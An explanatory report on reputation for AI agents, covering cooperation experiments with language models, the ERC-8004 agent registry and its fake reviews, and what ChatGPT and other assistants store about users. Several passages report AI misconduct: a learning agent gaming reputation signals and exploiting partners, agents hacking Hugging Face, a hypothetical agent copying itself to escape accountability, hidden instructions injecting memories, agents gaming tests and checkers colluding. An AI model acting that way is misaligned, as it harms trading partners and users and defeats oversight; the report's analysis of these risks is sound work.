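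Zhu and colleagues also tested replacing the messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents weren't told what the signals meant. Even when told that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. A written message can describe what happened and also say whether it was acceptable, which helps agents settle on a common standard. But the test doesn't show that words are better than a graded score such as the beta formula, because a 1 or 0 contains far less information than a score with a measure of confidence.

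### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in so many ways that no single one of them can explain the gap.

| | CoopEval, simple reputation | RepuNet | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Maximise your own points | Half selfish, half altruistic | Maximise your own long-term payoff |
| Models in each group | Several | One | One |
| Information about a partner | Moves in the partner's last three games | Verbal judgements and scores | Public messages from past recipients |
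| Partners | Random | Partly chosen | Random, and no pair meets twice |
| Cooperation without the mechanism | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Cooperation with it | 41% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows show results from the prisoner's dilemma for CoopEval and RepuNet, and from the donation game for gossip. In CoopEval's version of the dilemma, a payoff of 0.41 on the 0 to 1 scale means the models cooperated about 41 per cent of the time, so the figures are roughly comparable.

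Altruistic prompts and the choice of partners may explain part of RepuNet's success. They can't explain the success of gossip, since the agents in the gossip experiments were selfish and couldn't choose their partners. The form of the information is a more likely explanation. In CoopEval, each model saw a list of moves and had to work out whether a past defection was justified, whereas in the gossip experiments, a participant in the earlier interaction gave an opinion. Cooperation fell when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with labels, which supports this explanation.

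The mix of models probably matters too. Copies of one model are likely to judge an act the same way, whereas different models may disagree about who deserves help. In the mathematical theory, such disagreement badly damages cooperation. A real market would include agents from many companies, and CoopEval is closer to that than the other two experiments. The incentives also differed. Zhu and colleagues valued a payoff in the next round at 99 per cent of the same payoff now, while CoopEval's models had an 80 per cent chance of playing another round.

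No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time with the same models. A natural next experiment would give CoopEval's mixed population written judgements or a calculated score instead of raw moves. It would also help to use newer models, since by the end of 2026 some were much stronger than any of those tested. If the newer models follow incentives as closely as the reasoning models did in the gossip experiments, reputation should work better where it affects future payoffs and worse where it doesn't.

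### Language models as judges

An agent that keeps reputations has to judge other agents' conduct as well as respond to it. Wei and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could make such judgments in a three-player public goods game. They told the model a player's reputation, the other two players' reputations and whether the player contributed, then asked whether the player's move was good or bad. They asked about every combination 50 times, again using neutral labels for the two moves.

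When given only the rules of the game, both models approved of nearly every contribution and disapproved of nearly every refusal. This is close to image scoring, a simple rule that ignores whether the other players deserved help. The researchers then added to the prompt either a summary of what the leading eight norms have in common or an explanation that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, and that refusing could sometimes be acceptable.

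Both prompts made the models more willing to approve of a refusal, especially when both of the other players had bad reputations. But when only one did, the models approved of a good player's refusal in only a minority of cases, even though the "one bad, halt" principle requires good players to refuse in that situation.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving toward players who keep supporting a free rider. But the models are harsh on players who refuse to. Suppose the householder's assistant stops ordering from a parts seller that has cheated several customers. A model that judges this way might lower the assistant's reputation because it refused to deal with the seller. Other assistants would then have a reason to keep buying from that seller.

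The test didn't let a population act on the models' judgements, so the harm to cooperation is a prediction. The models might also judge differently when they have something at stake. In the gossip experiments, reasoning models that had just been refused help mostly criticised the donor, while chat models tended to make neutral comments. An assistant's designers could avoid the problem by writing the assessment rule into the software and using the language model only to establish what happened.

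### Learning to manage a reputation

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about trust and reputation, so they may be repeating familiar advice when they cooperate. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent without this background could learn to manage its reputation from its own reward alone. They trained small neural networks to decide how much to give a partner and what signal to send about a partner's behavior. The other players followed fixed rules.

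This is hard to learn because the reward for helping arrives late and through other people. An agent helps somebody, the recipient reports it, the report changes the agent's reputation, and a later partner then treats the agent differently. Standard trial-and-error methods use the total reward to estimate which earlier actions produced it. When the best behavior depended on the partner's reputation, the standard methods that Lin and colleagues tested failed to learn it. In the main experiment, agents trained with these methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

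The new method calculates the effect of each link in the chain and multiplies them:

change in later help = change in own action × effect of the action on the report × effect of the report on reputation × effect of reputation on the next partner's help

In the pump example, if lending raises the lender's reputation by 0.2, and this makes each of the next four plumbers 20 percentage points more likely to lend in return, the expected benefit is 4 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.6, more than the 1 that the lender gives up. The full method also counts indirect effects, in which a change in one player's reputation alters how that player treats others. The learner can't see the other players' rules, so it estimates those rules from the players' public behavior.

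In the main experiment, the learner faced one player who always defected and one who became more generous as its own and its partner's reputations rose. The learner reached 99 per cent of the payoff in a benchmark case of full cooperation. In separate tests against players who followed stern judging, it achieved between 93 and 95 per cent in groups of 5 to 30. These results show that an agent can learn to fit into a community that already uses reputations, but not that a group of learners would create such a community, because only one player was learning.

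The agent also learned to use reputation for its own benefit. It sent signals that raised the generous player's standing, because that player then gave more. In a prisoner's dilemma against two players who followed stern judging, it learned to get the highest payoff by exploiting partners in good standing. A good reputation in such a system may reflect skill at managing the rating rule as well as reliable conduct.

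When each pair met only once, the learner's payoff fell from 99 to 79 per cent of the benchmark. It still adjusted its giving to each partner's reputation, but it sent the same signal about every partner, whatever they had done. It had much less to gain from what it reported because it would not meet the same partner again. Pooled reputation relies on reports from agents that also have no prospect of meeting the same partner again.

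## Can open markets of AI agents rely on reputation scores?

Open markets of AI agents can't yet rely on reputation scores. In most of the experiments where reputation helped agents cooperate, each agent kept one identity throughout, but in an open market anyone can register as many agents as they like and rate other people's agents. Buyers can't trust the scores from the first large public registry, and each proposed fix solves only part of the problem.

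### From registration to rating

That registry, ERC-8004, keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Nobody decides who may join. Suppose the parts seller from the boiler example lists its sales agent there:

1. The seller registers the agent in the identity registry and receives a numbered digital token. Whoever holds the token controls the identity.
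2. The seller links the token to a registration file, which describes the agent and gives the addresses where other agents can reach it.
3. The householder's assistant finds the agent, looks up its feedback and orders a valve. It pays through a separate system such as x402, which lets software make small payments over the web.
4. The assistant posts feedback in the reputation registry. The feedback consists of a number, two optional tags such as "quality", and an optional link to a file that can include proof of payment. The assistant can revoke the feedback later, but the entry stays visible.
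5. The next buyer chooses which reviewers and tags to count, and the registry returns the average.

The design also includes a validation registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it wasn't yet running in mid-May 2026.

The rules on who may rate an agent became looser before *ERC-8004* launched. In the original draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the seller's agent authorised each buyer to leave feedback when it accepted the buyer's task. In the live version, anyone except an agent's owner and operators can rate it, even if they have never dealt with it. The old rule would have kept out strangers, but it wouldn't have stopped fraud, because a seller could accept sham tasks from accomplices.

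### The first study of the registry

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
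| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after cleaning | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of making or wrecking a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were little more than names. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no registration file. Some owners may have been reserving a name for later, but a buyer can't tell from the registry which agents are real.

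To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced the first money each reviewer's wallet had received and flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source. A shared source is only a warning sign, because a company that set up wallets for its customers would leave the same trail. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and tags, which looks much more like automation than independent customers.

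The researchers removed the reviews flagged as fake. Among agents that still had other feedback, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

### Four conditions for a usable score

The registry met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues say a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it.

**The numbers must measure the same thing.** ERC-8004 lets reviewers record anything from a star rating to a response time or a sum of money. On Base, 730 of the 764 entries above 100 were revenue figures. Comparing only entries with the same tag doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers used different scales. On Ethereum, some scores tagged "review" were out of 5 and others were out of 100.

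**A few entries must not be able to swing the result.** The registry calculates a plain average and accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, so one entry can move any score to any value. The entry needed is

(n + 1) × target − n × current average

where n is the number of existing ratings. If the seller's agent has 9 ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 180 lifts its average to 90. With a limit of 100 on each rating, the same change would take nine perfect ratings. In practice most agents had so few ratings that even this limit would hardly help. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed just one more perfect rating to reach 90.

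**Feedback must come from real dealings.** Depending on the blockchain, 98.7 to 100 per cent of the feedback entries included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, the researchers also checked payment records on Base, where only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 normally uses.

**Cheating must cost more than it earns.** Posting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, which on Base is about a quarter of a cent. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times that fee. Such a small sum gives thieves little incentive, so a market with much more money in it would probably attract more determined attacks than the study found.

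### Fake names and fresh starts

A Sybil attack uses many fake identities to raise or lower a score. This is especially easy with AI agents, since one person can run thousands of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them.

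A cheat can also use fake names one after another, dropping each when its record goes bad. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) studies this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the pump example, where some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. If names were permanent, everyone could cooperate with strangers and refuse only those who had just cheated. But if players can change names for free, a cheat can return under a new name and be treated as a stranger.

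One solution is to require newcomers to help established players who don't help them in return. Suppose a plumber borrows a pump and refuses to lend one back. The plumber gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 from lending in return, a gain of 1. If the plumber then has to start again under a new name and lend to someone who lends nothing, that deal has a payoff of −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. A plumber who expects to stay in the market therefore no longer gains by cheating.

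Honest newcomers also have to accept worse treatment until they establish a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one that treats newcomers this way. They also describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After the group exposed an impostor, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

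Designers of reputation scores for agents face the same choice. Hood's draft standard recommends that new agents start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60. An agent whose score has fallen to 0.2 would then do better to register again as a new agent. Starting everyone at zero, as EigenTrust does, removes that incentive but makes it harder for honest newcomers to find their first customers.

### Spending a good reputation

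An agent can sometimes gain the most by cheating when its reputation is at its highest. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this as a standard attack called oscillation, in which an actor builds up a reputation and then exploits it, possibly several times.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, worked out when this pays. In their model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business. The agent can earn a fee f on each dollar of business, or steal a share θ of the money it holds and start again with a damaged or new identity. Let β be the value today of a dollar received next period. If reputations change very slowly, the fees from a dollar of business in this and every future period are worth f/(1 − β) today. When θ is larger than this, a better reputation makes stealing more attractive, because it adds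 more to what the agent can steal than to the value of staying honest.

In the model's main numerical example, the fee is 6 cents per dollar and a thief can take 70 cents. If β is 0.95, honest work is worth $1.20 per dollar of regular business, so a better reputation makes theft less tempting. If β is 0.90, honest work is worth only 60 cents, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. The model assumes that the agent acts only to maximise profit, which many language models don't do but their owners might.

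A deposit can make stealing less profitable than honest work. If the agent had to put down 20 cents per dollar of business and lost it for stealing, theft would bring only 50 cents, compared with 60 from honest work. But the deposit also ties up money that an honest agent could have used elsewhere.

### Complaints and inflated ratings

Even real customers don't always rate honestly. A buyer who complains may get a bad rating in return, so buyers keep quiet and scores drift upward. According to Friedman and Resnick, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar urged users in 1998 to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users were afraid of retaliation. One buyer also told Friedman and Resnick that after a mix-up, the seller had sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment.

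They also cite two studies from 2000, one by Lucking-Reiley and colleagues and one by Bajari and Hortaçsu, which suggested that negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some kinds of goods. Positive comments had no clear effect, possibly because praise was so common that buyers learned little from it.

The same could happen with agents. ERC-8004 makes reviewers' addresses public, and a seller that gets a bad rating can rate the buyer's agent in return if that agent is registered. An assistant has a reason to stay silent if complaining would lose its principal future deals, even though it doesn't feel awkward about complaining. Ratings on Ethereum cluster at 100, but so many are suspected fakes that it's impossible to tell how much of this comes from fear, fraud or good service.

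### What the reputation belongs to

An agent can change completely overnight, while people's habits usually change slowly. The parts seller could replace the language model behind its agent, rewrite the instructions and keep the same ratings. It could also sell the token. ERC-8004 clears the payment wallet when a token changes hands, but the feedback stays with the agent's number, so the new owner gets the previous owner's reputation.

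*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists secret model swaps and owners who refuse responsibility for their agents' actions among the threats to agent identity. *Governable Individuals* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that keep learning. Their activity logs are attached to a registered name that "outlives the substrate it named".

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what makes an agent the same agent over time. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an agent as the same if its identity, memory and executable code continue, so its underlying model can change if the right person authorises it. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) measures how identifiable, continuous, consistent and persistent an agent's identity is, and whether it recovers after a disruption.

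These ideas help a user who wants to keep the same assistant after an upgrade, but they don't show whether its old ratings still apply, because an agent can keep its name and memories and still behave differently. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) warns that a system may correctly recall which values it puts first and then act against them.

The answer depends on what the reputation is for. A buyer who wants to predict whether the next valve will fit needs the record of the software that is running now. A record meant to discourage cheating has to follow whoever profits from the cheating, which is usually the firm. A marketplace could therefore keep a continuous record on the firm and give the agent's own record less weight after its model changes.

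It could do this by shrinking the parameters of the beta curve, as *Deliberative Curation* does when records age. If it cut them to a tenth of their values, an agent with 98 good sales and 2 bad ones would keep its score of 0.97, but the standard deviation would triple from about 0.017 to 0.05. A cautious buyer would then treat the agent more like a newcomer.

This works only if the marketplace knows about the change. Special hardware can certify which software is running, but a certificate for the new software doesn't show that it is the same agent as before. The marketplace would need both the certificate and a lasting record of who is responsible.

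### Proposed repairs

The easiest problem to fix is that the numbers measure different things. Xiong and colleagues suggest giving every tag a fixed unit and range. Hood divides the score into five parts: evidence of identity, proof of how the software ran, past behavior, other agents' opinions, and compliance with rules. Hood advises against taking a simple average of the five, so that a good record can't make up for a very doubtful identity.

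Separate scores are clearer but just as easy to fake. Using the median instead of the average would remove the effect of a single absurd rating, but the median fails once about half the ratings are false. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, more than 90 per cent of the feedback came from flagged reviewers.

**Proof of payment** would exclude reviewers who never bought anything. But cheats can pay themselves, so a count of payments is also easy to inflate. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from each buyer's own payments. The system finds other buyers who use the same providers and looks at what else those buyers have paid for.

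Suppose the householder's assistant regularly buys from a pipe supplier. A dishonest valve seller could create a thousand fake buyers and have them buy its valves, but it would only be paying itself. To influence the assistant, the fake buyers would also have to spend money at the pipe supplier. Anduin's rating for the valve seller cannot exceed the total that the fake buyers spend at suppliers the assistant already uses, however many fake buyers there are.

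Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total. They tested Anduin on 813 buyers who later tried a provider that was new to them. The table compares Anduin's most accurate version with two simpler methods.

| Ranking method | How often the buyer's next new provider came first | Cost of faking first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of faking a place in the top 25 for all 813 |
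|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting similar buyers did, but faking first place cost 23 times as much under Anduin. The protection was weaker for individual buyers. Faking first place with the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, cost only $291.

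More seriously, the test measured where buyers went next, not whether they were satisfied. A payment for a valve that doesn't fit looks the same as a payment for one that does. The guarantee also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the cheat, so it doesn't cover a seller that trades honestly for a year and then turns to fraud. Buyers with no history see no ratings, and new sellers have none until somebody connected to the buyer has paid them.

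**Verifying operators** makes it harder to start again under a new name. In Hood's draft, agents in the top tier must prove control of an internet domain, appear in a public log, or prove control of both a domain and a blockchain address. The tier is separate from the score because a verified firm may still do bad work. Verification also has to be strict enough to prevent multiple registrations, since a cheat who can buy one domain can usually buy more.

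Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to stop cheats from starting again under a new pseudonym without revealing people's names. An issuer would check who each person is and give them one permanent pseudonym for each market. They also consider an entry fee, which would make newcomers easier to trust but exclude people who have little to gain from the market.

**Validating the work** means checking what the agent did instead of asking customers. ERC-8004's design lets checkers rerun the computation with their own money at stake, or use cryptographic proofs or secure hardware, but none of these methods would show whether a valve fits a boiler. Checking also costs too much for small jobs. Ramji and colleagues note that evaluation services can have minimums of about $1, while a typical x402 payment is one cent. Chishti and colleagues add that agents can learn to pass familiar tests and that checkers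 can collude with the agents they check, so they recommend choosing checkers at random.

Another approach is to limit what a buyer can lose in the first place, as Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose in *AgentValve*.

### Credit files for agents

Hood proposes something like a credit bureau, which would combine several of these fixes. Hood argues that credit bureaus already know how to gather data on this scale and handle disputes and corrections.

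Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that an AI credit system is needed for agents that nobody owns. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after about 700 of its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state knew whom to sue because the agents had an owner. Lopez imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and moves its money to a wallet that only it controls. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one. A court would struggle to punish it, but sellers could check its record and refuse to rent it another server.

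The weakness of this argument is that ownerless agents are the least likely to stay tied to a bad record. Credit bureaus can follow people for decades because people have government-issued identifiers. An agent that can copy itself to a new server can probably also register under a new name. A credit file would stop it only if sellers also refused agents with no history, which would shut out honest newcomers too.

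For agents that do have owners, the law can handle much of the serious misconduct. Lopez describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project in November 2026, is meant to help people trace an agent to whoever runs it. But neither would help the householder's assistant tell a careful valve seller from a careless one when both are honest.

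Credit files could be useful in open markets of AI agents if the ratings come from real customers and the operators are known. The files would then largely be about the operators. For example, a file on the booking agent of a plumber who works alone would in effect be a file on the plumber.

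## Do assistants with memory already score their users?

Assistants with memory keep detailed profiles of their users, but these profiles contain mostly descriptions, not scores. Developers separately rate some users when they suspect serious misuse. One ChatGPT profile from 2025 included a count of "good" and "bad" interactions, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the count measured.

Remembering preferences, rating conduct and restricting service are different practices. An assistant might remember that the householder prefers morning appointments, which only helps to predict what the householder wants. If it marks the householder as unreliable for cancelling on two plumbers, it is rating conduct. If the company behind the assistant then blocks it from making bookings for the householder, the company is restricting service. Each can happen without the others. For example, a company can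 ban someone over a single message without keeping a score, and an assistant can store a rating that never affects anything.

### How an assistant's memory works

Chatting with a language model doesn't change the model. An assistant can recall earlier chats only because its software saves text about them and gives that text back to the model later. The security researcher Johann Rehberger worked out how ChatGPT did this in spring 2025 and explained it in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025):

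1. During a chat, the model saves short dated notes, such as "The user lives in Seattle". Users can ask for a note, but the model also writes them unprompted.
2. A separate process condenses past conversations into summaries of the user's interests, work and preferred style of answer.
3. Some summaries go beyond what the user said. For example, one of Rehberger's entries inferred an "analytical and structured problem-solving approach" from the kinds of task requested.
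4. The software adds usage data, including the user's device, the age of the account and the average length of messages.
5. When a new chat begins, the software inserts all of this into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It also adds everything the user typed in about 40 recent chats, but none of ChatGPT's replies.
6. The model generates its answers from the whole text, so any entry could affect any answer.

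Many of the entries had a confidence label, but in Rehberger's accounts the label was always "high". Unlike the beta score's standard deviation, it couldn't be used to tell a well-supported fact from a guess.

Users could read and delete the saved notes in their settings, but not the summaries, which Rehberger could see only by getting the model to print its own instructions. Rehberger also found that instructions hidden in outside content could still make ChatGPT save notes without the user's consent.

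### The "interaction quality" tally

*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) contains the best-known example of such a profile. Simon Willison, a software developer, asked ChatGPT to print everything under four of the headings in its instructions. The result correctly placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as a keen birdwatcher who was especially fond of pelicans. It also included inferences about his behavior, such as that he often cross-checked information.

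The profile affected ChatGPT's answers in ways he hadn't asked for. When he requested a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay" to the background. He also had to repeat a test of whether the model could guess where a photo was taken, because it already had his location.

The usage data included a line about his last 121 messages. It listed the most common topics and classed 30 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as "bad". The other 82 had neither label.

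The text may not be an exact copy of what ChatGPT stored, because language models sometimes fabricate text when asked to print their instructions. In one of Rehberger's tests, ChatGPT's output included three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. But the percentages in Willison's line match the counts, and Rehberger got the same headings and very similar entries from two other accounts, so the tally is probably real. The data behind it did contain errors, since the same profile listed Willison as active on two days in a one-day period. Not every profile had a tally. The matching line that Rehberger published covered eight messages and listed only their topic.

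Even if the tally was real, it may not have been a rating of Willison. "Interaction quality" could mean how well ChatGPT answered, how politely or clearly the user wrote, or how useful the exchange would be for improving the product. The wording fits a rating of the exchange better than one of the person. If it was a rating of him, the beta formula would turn 30 good and 9 bad messages into a score of 0.76, but there is no sign that OpenAI calculated one.

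The tally could have changed how ChatGPT treated him, because it was part of the text the model received before answering, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same questions with different tallies and comparing the answers. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella suggests this kind of experiment for remembered political views, illnesses and religious beliefs.

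A profile can also affect someone's reputation without any count. According to one of Rehberger's entries, "the user frequently tested AI-model vulnerabilities". That accurately describes a security researcher's job, but a model could also treat it as a warning about an attacker. In the RepuNet experiments, agents used written judgements like this to help decide whether to cooperate.

### Memory in 2026

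OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. The feature began with saved notes in April 2024, and OpenAI added the background summaries a year later. Its 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, introduced a more capable version of the background process. The new version updates entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes ChatGPT's new memory as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. In OpenAI's tests, the share of answers that used remembered facts correctly rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 82.8 per cent with the new one. The rate for keeping up with changes rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent, so the profile still failed to keep up in about a quarter of the test cases. These tests measured how well the memory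 works and did not score users.

ChatGPT users can now read and correct a summary of their profile. But according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary can leave out details, including some that OpenAI considers unsuitable for it, so users can't rule out a hidden rating by reading the summary. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention something less often but doesn't delete the source.

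Other assistants use different designs:

| | Where the information comes from | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Can edit a summary that may leave things out |
| Claude | Topics that Claude saves during chats and cloud-based tasks | Can read, edit or delete each topic |
| Gemini with Personal Intelligence | Google services such as Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, searched when needed | Can choose which services to connect and correct mistakes in chat |

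Anthropic's Claude shows how quickly these designs change. In September 2025, Willison reported that Claude kept no profile and searched old chats only when a user asked. By March 2026, it was building a running summary for both free and paid users, according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. It now saves separate topics while the user is still chatting.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user allows it. It never saves criminal history, immigration status or financial account numbers, even on request. That keeps some of the most damaging facts about a person out of the profile, but it doesn't stop Claude from noting ordinary conduct, such as cancelling appointments.

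### What ChatGPT saved about real users

Companies' descriptions show what a memory system is meant to store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually stored about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The participants used their right under EU data protection law to request copies of their ChatGPT records, then donated them. The records of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 saved notes, about 32 each.

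ChatGPT wrote nearly all the notes without being asked. Only 4 per cent followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". Searching for these phrases would have missed requests worded differently, but Garimella found an even smaller share, 0.6 per cent, in a larger set of 12,112 notes from 766 users.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the notes and found personal data in 28 per cent of them. About 7 per cent contained data that EU law specially protects, most often about health, and 35 per cent of the people with notes had health information saved. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of human reviewers only about 73 per cent of the time.

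The health notes seem inconsistent with OpenAI's statement in February 2024 that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users explicitly asked (Axios, *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, 2025). On its current help page, the company warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory.

Dash and colleagues also classed 52 per cent of the notes as psychological. Nearly three quarters of those recorded desires, a category that includes everyday preferences, so they were usually less intrusive than "psychological" sounds. But some were much more intrusive, such as one that described a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

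To check whether the notes were accurate, the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare each one with the user's messages and earlier notes:

| Support for the note | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on about 94 per cent of a sample of 50 notes. Some notes may have been better supported than they looked, because GPT-4o couldn't see the files users had uploaded.

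The study's headline claim that 84 per cent of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said is less reliable. The figure is the average share of words in a note that also appear in the user's messages or earlier notes, so a mistake that ChatGPT copied from one note to the next would count as well grounded. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that prompted it, the overlap was 47 per cent.

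If the table is right, the average person with saved notes had about three that were weakly supported or wrong. Such notes usually do little harm when they are about preferences. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which at worst leads to a poor music recommendation. A guess about conduct could do much more damage. If the householder asked how late fees work, an assistant could wrongly note that they don't pay bills on time. If a plumber's agent could see that note, the householder might have to pay in advance.

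The researchers sorted the notes by subject and didn't look for ratings of conduct. They also studied only the saved notes, not the background summaries and usage data where Willison found the tally. So their results can't show whether other users had a similar tally.

However, a company can produce ratings without storing them. Garimella had a language model read the notes of 577 people and judge how much each person relied on ChatGPT. The model classed 64 as relying on ChatGPT for medical advice and 46 as dependent on it for mental-health support. Garimella describes these results as a first pass that may contain errors. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10. Anyone with access to the notes could just as easily ask a model to judge who seems dishonest or likely to miss a payment.

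### People who never agreed to be remembered

Memory also covers people who have never used the assistant. Garimella found 703 notes, 5.8 per cent of the total, that identified somebody other than the user. More than a quarter of users had at least one such note. The notes included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, doctors' recommendations and the behaviour of ex-partners. The people described had no way to know about the notes or ask ChatGPT to delete them.

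Those notes came from conversations with the assistant, but personal agents can learn much more about other people because they also read what those people write. Security expert Hed Kovetz explains in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can read email, order goods and pay bills. Kovetz would like such help but doesn't trust any available agent with an email account, partly because it might exceed its instructions. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an agent reads the user's email and calendar.

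Some of what agents store about other people is harmless and useful, such as their preferences. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of Claude drafting an update for a user's manager in the style the manager likes.

An assistant with memory can easily start keeping trust records. Suppose the householder lets an agent manage an inbox that contains the plumber's messages, including two apologies for arriving late. If the agent saves "plumber often late" and uses the note when choosing whom to hire, it has started keeping a trust record on the plumber, even though nobody designed a scoring system and the plumber agreed only to write to a customer.

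Agents can also attach information to the wrong person. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists known problems with the version of Gemini that searches a user's email and photos. After someone buys heavy metal tickets for a brother, Gemini may suggest similar concerts to the buyer. It sometimes mistakes a mother for a grandmother, assumes that a user kept a purchase they returned, or repeats a mistake after the user has corrected it. If an agent made similar errors in a record of conduct, it could blame a plumber for an appointment that the householder cancelled.

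### Misuse flags and bans

Developers keep another set of records to prevent misuse, and these come much closer to reputation scores. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company deals with users who may be planning violence:

1. Automated systems scan what people write and how they behave, and flag possible violations of the rules.
2. Trained staff review the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time.
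3. They dismiss the case, send it for closer investigation or decide that the user has broken the rules.
4. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. In the most worrying cases, investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall level of risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

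The risk assessment rates what someone may do next based on what they have already written, so it is effectively a reputation score, although it may not be a number. OpenAI uses it only in a limited number of cases and doesn't give every user a public or permanent score. Banning linked accounts is also OpenAI's way of dealing with the easily created fake names that weaken reputation in open markets.

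Some risk information also reaches the model itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. One model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations to decide when to refuse a request or try to calm the user down. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separates them from the profile that personalises answers. It may later extend the method to areas such as biology and cyber security.

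In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, these notes improved ChatGPT's rate of safe responses by 52 per cent for harm to others and 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. The notes aren't always right, and they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations.

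Users have less control over these safety notes than over their preferences. OpenAI says it can still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off or the chat is temporary. This is reasonable, because a person planning an attack could otherwise turn the notes off. But someone whose note is wrong, such as a novelist who asked about poisons, can't fix it by changing a setting.

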